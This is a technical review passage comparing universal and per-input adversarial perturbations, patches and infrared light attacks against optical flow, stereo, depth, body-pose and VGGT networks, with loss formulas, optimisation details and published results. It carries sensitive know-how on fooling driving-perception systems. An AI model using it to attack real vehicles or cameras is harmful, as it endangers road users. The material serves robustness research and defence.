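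The contrast between FlowNetC and RAFT also appeared on HD1K, a second set of driving recordings, and on Spring, a set of rendered scenes. Patches changed FlowNetC's output by 67 pixels and RAFT's by 0.11 on HD1K, and by 70 and 0.04 pixels respectively on Spring. But Scheurer and colleagues optimised new patches for each dataset, so nobody has measured how much of its effect a patch optimised on KITTI keeps on a different kind of footage.

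A network that resists patches can still be unreliable in other conditions. In *FlowBench*, Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues (2025) tested 57 trained models under nine attacks and 23 kinds of image corruption, and found that the methods with the best benchmark accuracy were not reliable. Schrodi and colleagues could still steer the output of patch-resistant networks with whole-image perturbations made for a single frame pair.

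No one seems to have published patch tests on SEA-RAFT or WAFT, which Ruzicka and colleagues place with RAFT in the leading group on high-resolution drone video. SEA-RAFT still relies on correlation scores, but a second branch estimates an initial flow from the two frames together. This might help against false matches, as RAFT's context encoder seems to. WAFT instead shifts one frame's features to align with the other's. *Removing Cost Volumes from Optical Flow Estimators* (2025) questions whether the cost volume, the full table of correlation scores, is worth the large amount of memory and time it needs. A network without a cost volume would lack the component in which FlowNetC's false matches arise, but it might still be vulnerable. FlowNetS has no correlation layer either, and stripes at the worst position still added almost 6 pixels to its error.

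### Lights that change with every frame

*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacked RAFT and PWC-Net with nine infrared lights mounted on a plate that moved along a track in front of a camera. Matching relies on an object looking much the same in successive frames, and the lights disrupt it by changing the plate's brightness from one frame to the next. A striped disc instead confuses the matching with a repeating pattern that looks the same in both frames.

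The pattern changes over time but does not adapt to what the camera records. Before the attack, You and colleagues stopped the plate at successive positions and used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, to search for the light settings that disrupted the flow most. Because this search is too slow for a moving object, they then trained a small network to produce each setting from the previous one. At run time this network receives no image, so the first setting determines the entire sequence unless the network contains some randomness, which You and colleagues do not mention. The attack is therefore closer to a universal perturbation that varies over time than to a per-input one.

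This attack's strength is hard to compare with that of the patches because You and colleagues report no endpoint errors. Their main score approaches 1 as the moving object disappears from the flow field, leaving it blank. For RAFT with 15 refinement steps, the score was 0.81 without the attack and 0.91 with it. For the other speeds and distances they tested, they report only the scores under attack.

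The tests also show little about unseen conditions. You and colleagues describe the training environment as the same as the real one, and they do not say whether the tests included new speeds, distances or lighting. They also did not test random flashing or the per-frame settings from the search for comparison. Random flashing would show how much of the effect comes from optimisation rather than from flicker alone, and the per-frame settings would show how much of their effect the network retains.

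## Whole-image perturbations against optical flow networks

Two research groups computed both universal and per-input whole-image perturbations against the same flow networks, a comparison missing from the patch experiments. In both studies, the universal perturbations had only a small fraction of the effect of the per-input ones.

### Steering the flow of one frame pair

Schrodi and colleagues attacked Robust FlowNetC, PWC-Net and RAFT by changing pixel values by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 levels out of 255. They took small steps along the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, but minimised the distance between the network's output and a target flow field they chose. Perturbations made for a single frame pair could make the networks output the flow of a different street scene, or a flow field in the shape of the number 42, although the latter took 100 steps. On ten randomly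 chosen frame pairs, the output was closer to the target flow than to the true flow.

Universal perturbations optimised on driving footage were tested with bounds from 0.02 to 0.5. The smaller bounds hardly raised the networks' error, and only the larger ones caused a significant loss of accuracy. A bound of 0.5 lets every pixel change by half the brightness range, which is clearly visible.

The exceptions were mostly frames with dark, uniform areas such as shadows, or with large camera movement. The universal patterns for Robust FlowNetC and PWC-Net contained visible repeated motifs, as do the patches that cause false matches. Shadows have little texture, so even a faint pattern may be the most distinctive feature to match there. Averaging over many frames hides such cases, and Schrodi and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit them.

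They concluded that well-designed flow networks are vulnerable only to perturbations made for the specific image pair being attacked. They wrote that, in practice, the networks are robust as long as the attacker has no access to the image stream. They plotted the errors rather than listing them, so a retained share cannot be calculated from their results.

### An attack that works at the size limit

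Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn provide the missing numbers in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*. They criticise the earlier attack for taking so few fixed-size steps that it cannot exceed the bound. It therefore stops as the perturbation nears the limit, even though further optimisation could still improve it.

Their own attack, the Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack, replaces the fixed steps with a penalty. Let $\delta$ contain the changes to both frames, $\check f$ be the attacked output, $g$ the target flow and $D$ the mean endpoint distance between two flow fields. The attack minimises

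$$D(\check f,g)+\mu\,\max\!\big(0,\ \|\delta\|_2-\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values in the two frames. Within the limit the second term is zero, so only the distance to the target matters. Outside it the penalty grows with the excess, and a large $\mu$ makes any excess cost more than it gains. The factor $\sqrt n$ makes the limit independent of image size. In the main experiments $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, which allows a root-mean-square change of 0.5 per cent of the colour range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255.

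The optimiser, L-BFGS, uses the differences between successive gradients to estimate how the slope changes. It can then choose better steps than it could by following the sign of each gradient. On all five networks and at every size tested, the attack brought the output closer to the target than the earlier method did.

The usual target is zero flow, where the network predicts no motion anywhere. Schmalfuss and colleagues prefer this target for universal perturbations because it is the same for every input, whereas a reversed flow depends on the scene. The closer the predicted flow is to zero, the stronger the attack.

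The choice of loss makes a large difference. Per-input perturbations left RAFT's output 3.76 pixels from zero flow when optimised for mean endpoint distance, but 10.51 pixels when optimised for squared distance. The cosine loss from the patch attacks had no effect. The supplement reports that the output moved by 0.00 pixels, so the resulting distance of 32.37 pixels is RAFT's distance from zero flow without an attack. The cosine loss depends only on direction, and a zero vector has none, so the optimiser had no gradient.

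### How much motion each kind erases

The table gives the remaining distance to zero flow, in pixels, on the KITTI test images. A perturbation can use separate patterns for the two frames or add the same pattern to both. The universal perturbations in this comparison were tested on the same images that Schmalfuss and colleagues used to optimise them.

| Perturbation | FlowNet2 | SpyNet | PWC-Net | RAFT | GMA |
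|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input, separate patterns | 3.22 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 3.76 | 3.59 |
| Per-input, same pattern in both frames | 4.16 | 5.84 | 3.82 | 5.35 | 4.78 |
| Universal, separate patterns | 22.03 | 14.57 | 19.13 | 28.88 | 28.49 |
| Universal, same pattern in both frames | 20.49 | 14.19 | 18.99 | 28.53 | 27.17 |

With separate patterns, per-input perturbations erased 88 per cent of the motion that RAFT normally reports, and universal ones erased 11 per cent. The retained share is

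$$R=\frac{32.37-28.88}{32.37-3.76}\approx 12\%.$$

The wall patches for TartanVO retained 70 per cent on known flights. The two experiments differ in far more than the network, but the contrast is large, and none of the loss here comes from unseen images.

The most a per-input attack could do is erase all of the motion, which would lower RAFT's retained share only from 12 to 11 per cent. Stronger per-input attacks such as *CosPGD*, which accounts for how well the output already aligns with the target at each pixel, could therefore hardly change the comparison.

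This holds only for erasing motion. An attack that aims for a large error can move the output much further than to zero. In one test with reversed flow as the target and the cosine loss, per-input perturbations moved RAFT's output by 81 pixels on average, compared with 29 pixels for the zero-flow attack, though they did not bring it close to the target. Universal perturbations might retain an even smaller share of this larger effect.

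### Why the same pattern in both frames did better

For per-input perturbations, using a separate pattern for each frame was stronger than using the same pattern in both, except on PWC-Net. For universal perturbations, the same pattern was stronger on all five networks, bringing the output closer to zero by 0.14 pixels on PWC-Net and up to 1.54 on FlowNet2. Separate patterns can be identical, so the search for them must have missed better solutions.

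Schmalfuss and colleagues suggested overfitting to batches as the reason the same pattern in both frames was stronger. They also considered whether such a pattern supports an estimate of zero flow, since it stays at the same pixels and so looks like something that has not moved. However, it was again stronger on every network when they repeated the test with reversed flow as the target, so they concluded that the effect did not depend on the target.

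The reversed-flow test does not rule out the explanation that the pattern merely looks stationary, because shrinking a flow towards zero also brings it closer to its reverse. RAFT's unattacked output is 64.74 pixels from its own reverse, twice its distance to zero. Universal perturbations reduced this distance by only 3.7 pixels, to 61.04, with separate patterns and by 4.6 pixels, to 60.15, with the same pattern. A pattern that merely looked stationary could produce changes of that size without reversing any motion. A fairer test would use a target that a shrinking flow moves away from, such as the original flow at twice its length.

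The batch explanation is still plausible. The per-input attack took 20 optimisation steps on each frame pair. The universal attack took one step on each batch of four pairs and went through the whole set 25 times. Each step involved ten gradient computations, so a frame pair contributed to about 200 gradients in the per-input attack and 250 in the universal one. The effort per pair was similar, but each universal step could undo some of the progress made on the previous batch. L-BFGS is also less suited to changing batches, because a difference between two gradients may then come from the new images rather than from the slope.

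The reported 11 per cent may therefore understate what a universal perturbation can do. Even if a better search doubled that figure, it would be only a quarter of what per-input perturbations erased.

### Unseen frames and other networks

Schmalfuss and colleagues also optimised universal perturbations on the KITTI training images and applied them to the test images. They used the same pattern in both frames and measured how far the network's output moved from its output on clean images. Each row below is the network used for the optimisation, and each column is the network tested. Values are in pixels.

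| Optimised on | Tested on FlowNet2 | Tested on SpyNet | Tested on PWC-Net | Tested on RAFT | Tested on GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 3.29 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| SpyNet | 2.69 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 1.87 | 2.14 |
| PWC-Net | 2.22 | 0.57 | 2.99 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| RAFT | 1.17 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 3.52 | 3.95 |
| GMA | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.19 | 3.81 |

The universal perturbations moved the output of the network used for the optimisation by 2.25 to 3.81 pixels. For RAFT, the shift was 3.52 pixels, about 12 per cent of the 29.12 pixels achieved by per-input perturbations. Testing on unseen images seems to explain little of this loss. On the images used for the optimisation, the universal pattern brought RAFT's output 3.84 pixels closer to zero, so it must have moved the output by at least that much. Most of the loss therefore comes from using one pattern for many frame pairs, whereas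 the wall patches lost almost as much of their effect from new starting positions as from being used for many flights.

The held-out results also allow a rough estimate of the unattacked distance to zero for the networks where it is unknown. This distance is at most the distance left after an attack plus the distance the attack moved the output. Adding the two published figures gives about 24 pixels for FlowNet2, 16 for SpyNet, 22 for PWC-Net and 31 for GMA. The estimate assumes that the perturbations moved the output equally far on both sets of images and always towards zero. For RAFT, the same sum gives 32.05 pixels, close to the measured 32.37. On these figures, the universal perturbations with one pattern in both frames retained roughly 14 to 21 per cent of the per-input effect across the five networks, so RAFT is not an exception.

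The estimate also affects the study's ranking of networks. Schmalfuss and colleagues found SpyNet the most robust and the more accurate RAFT and GMA among the least robust, and took this as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But an attack that pushes flow toward zero can change a short flow less than a long one. SpyNet's estimated displacements seem to be about half as long as RAFT's, so part of its apparent robustness may come from underestimating fast motion. The per-input attack removed roughly 72 per cent of the motion on SpyNet and 88 per cent on RAFT, a smaller difference than the distances in pixels suggest.

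How well a perturbation transfers between two networks depends strongly on which one it was optimised on. The perturbation optimised on FlowNet2 moved RAFT's output by 2.88 pixels, 82 per cent as much as RAFT's own perturbation did, but RAFT's moved FlowNet2's output by only 1.17 pixels. SpyNet's perturbation affected all five networks to a similar degree. RAFT's perturbation worked well on GMA and GMA's on RAFT, as expected from their closely related designs, but both worked poorly on the other networks. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that the transferable patterns exploit general image features, while the finer patterns optimised on RAFT and GMA affect only those two.

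The results differed on Sintel, a set of scenes from an animated film. Every universal perturbation moved RAFT's output by 6.79 to 8.44 pixels, whichever network it came from. RAFT may simply be sensitive to small changes in these scenes. Random noise of the same size could test this, but neither the Sintel nor the KITTI results include such a test. The study only plots its per-input results for Sintel, without exact figures, so the retained share is hard to calculate. It may be larger than on driving footage.

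### How far the two studies agree

The two groups measured different things. Schrodi and colleagues measured the error against the true flow $y$, while Schmalfuss and colleagues measured how far the output moved. For any perturbation, the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|D(\check f,y)-D(f,y)\big|\ \le\ D(\check f,f),$$

where $f$ is the output on clean images. A perturbation that moves RAFT's output by 3.5 pixels could raise its error by 3.5 pixels or not at all. The first study's measure therefore makes universal perturbations look weaker.

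Schrodi and colleagues, however, allowed larger perturbations. Their bound of 0.02 on every pixel permits a root-mean-square change of up to 0.02, four times the limit in the second study. They still found little effect, perhaps because their optimiser was weaker. Both studies found that universal perturbations lose most of the per-input effect, despite using different norms, optimisers and measures, so neither result is likely to be a quirk of one method.

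It is less clear whether the remainder is harmless. RAFT's ordinary error on KITTI was 5.86 pixels in the patch experiments, so an additional movement of 3.5 pixels is not negligible. The universal perturbations also moved the networks' output 1.6 to 4.6 times as far as patches optimised by Ranjan and colleagues' method did. A network that resists patches may therefore be less resistant to a faint pattern over the whole image.

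The condition about access to the image stream is also too broad if it covers every kind of attack. FlowNetC breaks down under stripes not adapted to the images, and You et al. prepared their light patterns without a live camera view. The condition is better supported for whole-image perturbations, although these still have a weaker effect without access to the stream.

For odometry, the form of the remaining error matters as much as its size. Suppose a universal perturbation shortened all displacements between two frames by a tenth. For small movements, the estimated direction of travel would stay the same, because single-camera odometry does not use the overall length of the translation. The estimated rotation would shrink by a tenth, so a 90-degree turn would come out as 81 degrees, and the same error would recur at every turn. A real perturbation would shorten some displacements more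 than others and could also change the direction. Neither study passed the altered flow to a pose network, so the effect on a trajectory remains unknown.

### What recent benchmarks test

Most newer robustness benchmarks use disturbances that were not optimised against a network. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) applied 20 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, compression and weather, to rendered video and found all nine flow models it tested sensitive. Like the 2022 attack study, it measured how far each model's output moved from its output on the clean images. Some of the corruptions, such as frost on a lens, resemble a universal perturbation because they stay much the same from frame to frame, but their patterns do not exploit any particular weakness of the network.

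Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, tested 33 model variants under 24 corruptions of real video. They reported both how far the output moved and how much the error changed, two measures that the whole-image studies used separately. Losing local detail, for example through JPEG compression or droplets on the lens, harmed the models' performance more than fog or altered colours did. The corruptions were much larger than the attack perturbations. The mildest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.08, sixteen times the root-mean-square limit in the main experiments of Schmalfuss and colleagues. Good results on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a network can resist a faint pattern optimised to mislead it.

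Agnihotri and colleagues did include adversarial attacks in *FlowBench*, but their overall finding does not separate universal perturbations from per-input ones.

*On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (Reijalt, Gielisse et al., 2026) tests models on new, unaltered footage, including 1,000 hand-annotated frame pairs. A quarter of these pairs show repetitive textures, and another quarter show a still scene under changing light. Models that beat RAFT on the standard benchmarks often did no better on real video, and some did worse. A ranking of attacked networks on KITTI may also be unreliable for other footage, as the Sintel results suggest.

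### Defences against per-input attacks

Schrodi and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which a network is trained further on images altered by an attack. They computed new per-input perturbations during training and used each altered frame pair together with the original. This made all three networks more robust, even against a stronger attack not used in training, but training with small perturbations gave little protection against large ones.

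The paper describes the loss of accuracy on clean images as small for RAFT and PWC-Net, but its own figures show a clear loss for RAFT. RAFT's error on clean images rose from 5.47 pixels to 5.96 after training at a perturbation bound of 0.002, and to 10.15 at a bound of 0.02. The RAFT network trained at the larger bound is more robust, but its error on clean images is almost twice that of the original.

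*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that needs no training. It shifts the image by a few pixels in various directions, computes the network's features for each copy, shifts the features back and averages them. Shifts of up to three pixels each way give 49 copies. After realignment, the features of the scene should largely agree, while the errors caused by the perturbation should partly cancel. If those errors were uncorrelated, averaging 49 of them would reduce their typical size to a seventh.

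On the optical flow network RAFT, the defence recovered at most 29.2 per cent of the accuracy lost to per-input attacks, compared with up to 71.9 per cent for stereo matching. It also recovered 7.5 per cent of the accuracy lost in snow and 3.7 per cent of that lost in rain, neither of which is optimised against the network.

Lao and colleagues did not test universal perturbations on flow, but the defence might work on them too. Shifting an altered image keeps the scene and the perturbation aligned with each other but moves both relative to the grid on which the network samples its features. Universal and per-input perturbations may both depend on their position relative to that grid, because the optimiser fits them to fixed pixels.

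Defences against patches have to find the altered area before they can remove it. Scheurer and colleagues examined two such defences and called them "an empty promise" in the title of their study. Oei and colleagues cite that study as evidence that specialised optimisation may overcome existing defences. A whole-image perturbation has no separate area to remove, so these defences would suit it poorly even if they worked well on patches.

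## Stereo, depth and body-pose networks

Both flow studies found a large gap between universal and per-input perturbations, but this gap does not appear in every task. Universal perturbations did almost as much damage as per-image ones to networks that locate human joints, but had roughly a tenth of their effect on networks that estimate depth from a single photograph. Universal perturbations also broke several stereo networks on unseen images, but the only per-pair attack available for comparison is weak. The studies used different bounds and metrics, which may explain much of the difference between tasks.

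### Perturbations for one stereo pair

A stereo network receives two images taken at the same moment by cameras mounted side by side. For each pixel it estimates the disparity $d$, the horizontal distance between a point's positions in the two images. With focal length $f$ and a distance $b$ between the cameras, the depth is

$$z=\frac{f\,b}{d}.$$

Stereo matching resembles optical flow, except that points can shift only along a horizontal line. If the true disparity is 2 pixels and the network estimates 50, the object appears to be at 1/25 of its true distance.

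In *Stereopagnosia* (2020), Wong, Mundhra and Soatto computed small perturbations for single stereo pairs. These also misled networks with a different design and a different training loss, but had only a weak effect on the next frame of the same drive, even though it looked much like the original. A universal perturbation could still work, because each of these was optimised on only one pair.

### One tile for every pair

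Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, optimised a single pattern for a whole dataset. The pattern is two 64 by 64 pixel tiles, one for the left image and one for the right. Forty copies of a tile cover an image of 256 by 640 pixels.

The optimisation made one pass through about 47,000 pairs of KITTI driving images. For each pair, it computed the gradient with the current pattern applied, averaged it over the forty copies, changed the tile slightly and clipped the result to the bound. The reference was the network's own output on the clean pair. With no perturbation at the start, the error against that reference is zero and gives no gradient, so Berger and colleagues added a little random noise to the reference.

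They tested the patterns on 40 pairs from KITTI 2015 not used in the optimisation. The table gives the percentage of wrong pixels, using the usual cut-offs of three pixels and five per cent. The bounds are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.02 is about 5 levels out of 255.

| Network | Clean | Own pattern, 0.005 | Own pattern, 0.02 | AANet's pattern, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.47 | 7.62 | 48.43 | 48.43 |
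| DeepPruner | 1.28 | 8.90 | 52.74 | 52.66 |
| PSMNet | 4.25 | 28.97 | 87.72 | 61.66 |

Random noise within the same bounds had little effect, so the damage comes from the structure of the pattern. The pattern optimised on AANet harmed DeepPruner as much as the one optimised on DeepPruner itself. On PSMNet, the AANet pattern added about 69 per cent as many wrong pixels as the one optimised on PSMNet.

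The patterns also worked on FlyingThings3D, a set of rendered scenes with randomly placed objects. Berger and colleagues tested them on versions of the networks trained on rendered images, so both the images and the network weights were new. Patterns optimised on the KITTI version of each design raised the endpoint error from 1.30 to 9.47 pixels for AANet, from 1.25 to 14.77 for DeepPruner and from 1.27 to 18.88 for PSMNet. The effect was weaker when the design also differed, with AANet's pattern raising PSMNet's error to only 6.86 pixels.

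Repeating a tile made the perturbation more effective on these new scenes. A pattern that could vary freely over the whole image was also among the most effective on KITTI, but on FlyingThings3D it made 36 per cent of AANet's pixels wrong, compared with 46 per cent for the tiled pattern. Some of the full-size patterns contained a visible road. A repeated tile is less dependent on the dataset because it cannot adapt to the usual layout of a driving scene, with road at the bottom and sky at the top.

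### How strong a per-pair attack would be

Berger and colleagues compared their universal patterns with per-pair perturbations made by the method of Wong, Mundhra and Soatto. On AANet, the universal pattern was about as strong as the per-pair perturbations at small bounds and stronger at large ones. This suggests that the per-pair search, which took only one gradient step for each pair, was weak.

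The retained share can still be bounded from below, because no attack can make more than 100 per cent of the pixels wrong. For AANet at the larger bound,

$$R\ \ge\ \frac{48.43-1.47}{100-1.47}\approx 48\%.$$

The same calculation gives at least 52 per cent for DeepPruner and 87 per cent for PSMNet. At a bound of 0.005, the lower limits are only 6, 8 and 26 per cent, too low to narrow down the true shares much.

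The smaller bound is fairer to compare with the per-input and universal results for flow, where the root-mean-square change was at most 0.005. At that bound, the stereo patterns left more than 90 per cent of AANet's and DeepPruner's pixels correct. Perturbation size therefore explains part of the apparent difference between stereo and flow, but it can't explain all of it, since universal perturbations with a bound of 0.02 hardly harmed the flow networks that Schrodi and colleagues tested.

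### Patterns on a real surface

Berger and colleagues imagine a physical version of their attack in which each lens has its own filter, so each camera can be given a separate pattern. A poster or a painted wall, however, looks nearly the same to both cameras. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) imposed this condition on patches in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*. They optimised on 200 KITTI pairs and tested on 200 others, using nine networks that included PSMNet and several newer designs.

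The patches transferred badly. Liu and colleagues optimised patches on each of nine networks and tested them on the other eight, targeting four stages of the networks' computation in turn. They rated transfer as poor in 61, 66, 72 and 72 of the 72 pairings. The good transfer in the 2022 study may therefore depend on giving the two cameras different patterns, which can make matching points look unlike each other. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a patch covers less than a tenth of the image and Liu and colleagues counted errors only inside it.

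They then searched about 44,000 combinations of simple visual features, such as shape, repetition and texture, without gradients. The patterns they found worked on unseen images and on some pairs of networks where every optimised patch had failed. Successful patterns tended to have many gaps, repeated blocks and sharp texture. As with the hand-drawn stripes for optical flow, a simple design worked better than pixel-by-pixel optimisation, so results from optimised patches underestimate how effective a shared pattern can be.

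*DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for RAFT-Stereo, a relative of the flow network RAFT. The network estimated that a patch of plainly repeated texture 7 metres from the camera was 7.1 metres away. When the repeats had regular horizontal and vertical gaps between them, the estimate rose to 14.1 metres. Xing and colleagues found that repetition alone creates too little matching ambiguity within a small patch.

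### Depth from a single image

A network that estimates depth from one photograph has no second image to match it with, so it must rely on what it learned in training, such as the usual size of a car. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, ran per-image and universal attacks on the same networks, with perturbations bounded at 16 levels out of 255. They optimised the universal perturbations on 17,913 KITTI images and tested both kinds on a separate set of 6,852.

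The table gives the root-mean-square depth error in metres. It shows the strongest of the three universal optimisers they tried in each setting.

| Network | Clean | Per-image, one step | Per-image, 20 steps | Universal, depth only | Universal, depth and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.22 | 11.54 | 35.05 | 7.17 | 9.38 |
| VGG-16 | 4.42 | 11.50 | 37.40 | 7.50 | 8.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.17 | 11.58 | 42.27 | 7.26 | 9.76 |

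The depth-only universal perturbations retained 8 to 10 per cent of the error added by the 20-step per-image attack, but 40 to 44 per cent of the error added by the one-step attack. Using a weak per-image attack as the reference can therefore make the share four or five times too large, and the stereo comparison used a weak one.

The last column comes from perturbations that Zhang and colleagues optimised to mislead both the depth network and a second network that labels each pixel as road, car and so on. These retained 13 to 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels add information about the content of the scene. But if the depth-only search had found the perturbation with the largest depth error, adding a second goal could not have increased that error on the images it was optimised on. Either the depth-only search was weak or the second goal helped the perturbation work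 on new images.

A better search algorithm might raise the retained share well above 17 per cent. In the published pseudocode, each batch starts again from clean images, and the algorithm adds the resulting perturbation to the running total without checking which images the current pattern still fails to affect. Berger and colleagues instead computed every gradient with the current pattern in place.

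Per-image perturbations can also follow the outlines of objects, which a fixed pattern cannot do because outlines are in different places in every image. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, made whole scenes appear 10 per cent closer or farther away, to within about 0.5 per cent of the target depth. Their perturbations lay mainly along object outlines, with some concentration on the road. These perturbations did not transfer between networks unless they were optimised for several networks at once.

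These networks are now dated. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes a shift to depth foundation models, which start from large pretrained image models and then train on many images with measured depth. They are meant to work on unfamiliar cameras and scenes. The 2020 figures come from small networks trained on KITTI alone, so the same shares may not hold for the newer models.

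### Body pose

Body-pose networks locate joints such as knees and elbows in a picture of a person. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2019) found that universal perturbations with a bound of 16 left 9.9 per cent of the original accuracy on unseen images, compared with about 8 per cent for per-image perturbations.

These percentages are the share of clean-image accuracy that remains after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. A joint counts as correct if the estimate lies within half a head size of the true position. If a network located 90 per cent of the joints on clean images, 9.9 per cent of that would be about 9 per cent of the joints. The universal perturbations removed 90.1 per cent of the accuracy and the per-image ones about 92 per cent, so the universal perturbations retained 98 per cent of the per-image effect.

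The per-image attack used only ten steps. With 100 steps, it left less than 5 per cent of the accuracy even at a bound of 8, so the 98 per cent share is somewhat too high. The true share in this metric must still be at least 90 per cent, because no attack can remove more than all of the accuracy. Optimising the universal attack on about 2,500 images instead of all 25,925 weakened it only moderately, leaving 18 per cent of the accuracy.

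When Shah and colleagues increased the contrast of the patterns, they saw limbs, heads and shoulders scattered across the image. Networks under attack often predicted much the same wrong pose for different pictures, although the patterns had not been optimised to produce any particular pose. For each joint, most of these networks produce a map of how likely the joint is to be at each position. A pattern full of false limbs gives such a network false candidates for joint positions, wherever the real person stands.

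DeepPose does not fit this explanation. It outputs the joint coordinates directly, and its universal pattern showed no human figures. Yet DeepPose kept only 2.8 per cent of its accuracy, less than any other network. Human-like shapes may be how a universal pattern misleads one type of network, but a pattern can succeed without them.

Shah and colleagues flipped both kinds of perturbation to test how much their effect depends on position. Per-image perturbations reduced accuracy to 5 to 10 per cent of its original level, but only to 70 to 75 per cent when flipped. Universal perturbations were equally damaging either way.

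They were much less universal across networks. On a network design they were not optimised on, they left between 42 and 89 per cent of the accuracy intact. In stereo, by contrast, the pattern optimised on AANet was almost as effective on DeepPruner.

### Bounds and metrics

| Task | Bound (levels out of 255) | What the metric records | Retained share on unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body pose | 16 | Joints within half a head size | 90–98% |
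| Stereo | 5 | Pixels wrong by more than a threshold | At least 48–87% |
| Depth from one image | 16 | Size of the error in metres | 8–17% |

Perturbation size does not explain the difference between the body-pose and depth results, because both studies used a bound of 16. This bound is generous, since Shah and colleagues estimated from a survey of 36 people that a viewer would have a 78 per cent chance of noticing a perturbation of this size.

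The metric may matter more. The two tasks with high shares are scored by how many errors exceed a threshold, while the one with low shares is scored by the size of the errors, as in the flow studies. Suppose a stereo network has a clean error of 1 pixel everywhere, which a universal perturbation raises to 6 pixels and per-pair perturbations raise to 50. If every true disparity is below 100 pixels, both attacks push every pixel over the error threshold, so the retained share is 100 per cent. Measured by error size, the share is $(6-1)/(50-1)$, about 10 per cent.

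A count of wrong outputs does not rise when an output that is already wrong gets worse, so it hides any further advantage of the per-input attack. Root-mean-square error instead gives extreme errors more weight. One pixel off by 40 metres adds as much to the sum of squares as a hundred pixels off by 4 metres. None of the three studies reports both attacks in both kinds of metric, so the contrast in the table could come largely from the choice of metric.

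### Recognising content and matching images

One possible explanation is that networks that recognise content are easier to mislead with a shared pattern than networks that match two images, because a false limb can look like a limb on any background, while a match depends on the particular scene. Park and colleagues similarly found that many universal perturbations for image classifiers visibly resembled the category they were meant to produce. However, they picked the clearest examples by hand, and the optimisation sometimes failed to produce a recognisable pattern.

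Berger and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect stereo networks to be harder to mislead than single-image depth networks. A single image does not determine depth, so a network has to rely on what it learned in training, and a perturbation can change its estimate. Because two images determine depth wherever there is enough texture, Berger and colleagues call it surprising that stereo networks can be misled at all.

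The measurements do not follow this pattern. Depth from a single image depends entirely on recognition, yet it has the lowest retained share of the three tasks. Stereo is a matching task, yet one perturbation carried over to unseen streets, other networks and rendered scenes, even though its bound was a third of that used for depth and body pose. The tasks use different metrics, which weakens the comparison of shares but does not account for the seven- to fifteen-fold rise in endpoint error on a new dataset.

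The idea may still be partly right, because stereo networks do not match everywhere. Sky and road offer little to match, so the network relies there on what it has learned. The damage was greatest in such areas. Under its own pattern, AANet was wrong on 73 per cent of sky pixels and 59 per cent of vegetation, but on only 17 per cent of cars and 14 per cent of trucks. The design of the networks also supports the idea. PSMNet passes the features of both images to later layers without comparing them directly. DeepPruner is similar but adds a step that searches for matching features, and at the larger bound its error was 53 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for PSMNet.

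But a change unrelated to matching helped PSMNet just as much. Berger and colleagues replaced 25 of its ordinary convolutions with deformable ones, which adjust where they sample the image instead of using a fixed grid. This cut the error to 52 per cent, and combining both changes cut it to 39 per cent. Even on cars, the error was 17 per cent, far above AANet's overall clean error of 1.5 per cent. So weak texture cannot account for all the damage. A more direct test of the idea would run universal and strong per-pair attacks on the same stereo networks and report the errors in pixels separately for textured and textureless areas.

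## A multi-view model that estimates camera pose and scene shape together

The universal perturbations for stereo, depth and body-pose networks did measurable damage. Against the Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer (VGGT), however, one fixed pattern had little more effect than random noise, while perturbations made for each scene had two to three times the effect. Song and colleagues, who reported this in August 2026, argue that a fixed pattern cannot adapt to the geometry of a scene seen from several viewpoints, but their results do not fit this explanation well.

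### Collapsing the point cloud

*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that takes one to several hundred images of a scene. In less than a second, it estimates the camera pose and a depth map for each image, a 3D point for each pixel, and the tracks of points across the images. Unlike TartanVO, VGGT relates all the images to one another at once.

Song and colleagues attack the point cloud. Their loss is the average distance of the estimated points $\hat P$ from the origin,

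$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\hat P|}\sum_{p\in\hat P}\|p\|_2 ,$$

and the attack minimises it, so that the scene shrinks towards a single point. They report the Chamfer distance between the clouds from clean and altered images. In its common form, this measure takes each point's distance to the nearest point in the other cloud, averages these distances within each cloud and adds the two averages.

### A generator as a third kind of attack

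The study compares PGD, run on each scene for 10 or 20 steps, with a universal perturbation and a trained generator. The generator $G$ is a second network, which takes the views of a scene $s$ and puts out a perturbation for each of them in one pass. With $f$ for VGGT's point-cloud output and $w$ for the generator's weights, training looks for

$$w^\star=\arg\min_w\sum_s \mathcal{L}\big(f(s+G(s;w))\big).$$

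Like a universal perturbation, the weights are the same for every scene, but the output changes with the images. After training, the attack needs no gradients and does not have to run VGGT.

The idea dates from work on classifiers. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained such networks to produce either a perturbation specific to an input image or a universal one generated from a fixed random pattern.

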